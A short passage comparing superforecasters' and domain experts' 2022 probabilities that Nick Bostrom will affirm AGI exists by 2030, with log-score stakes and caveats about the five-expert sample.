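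The XPT will provide a fairer comparison, because two groups answered an identical question at the same time. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%. A few months later, Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, using its own definition. On a logarithmic score, the experts will beat the superforecasters by about 3.2 bits if Bostrom affirms it, and lose by only about an eighth of a bit if he doesn't. Only five experts answered, and the result will depend on one philosopher's judgment, so even a clear "yes" would be better evidence about the superforecasters' 1% than about AI experts in general.
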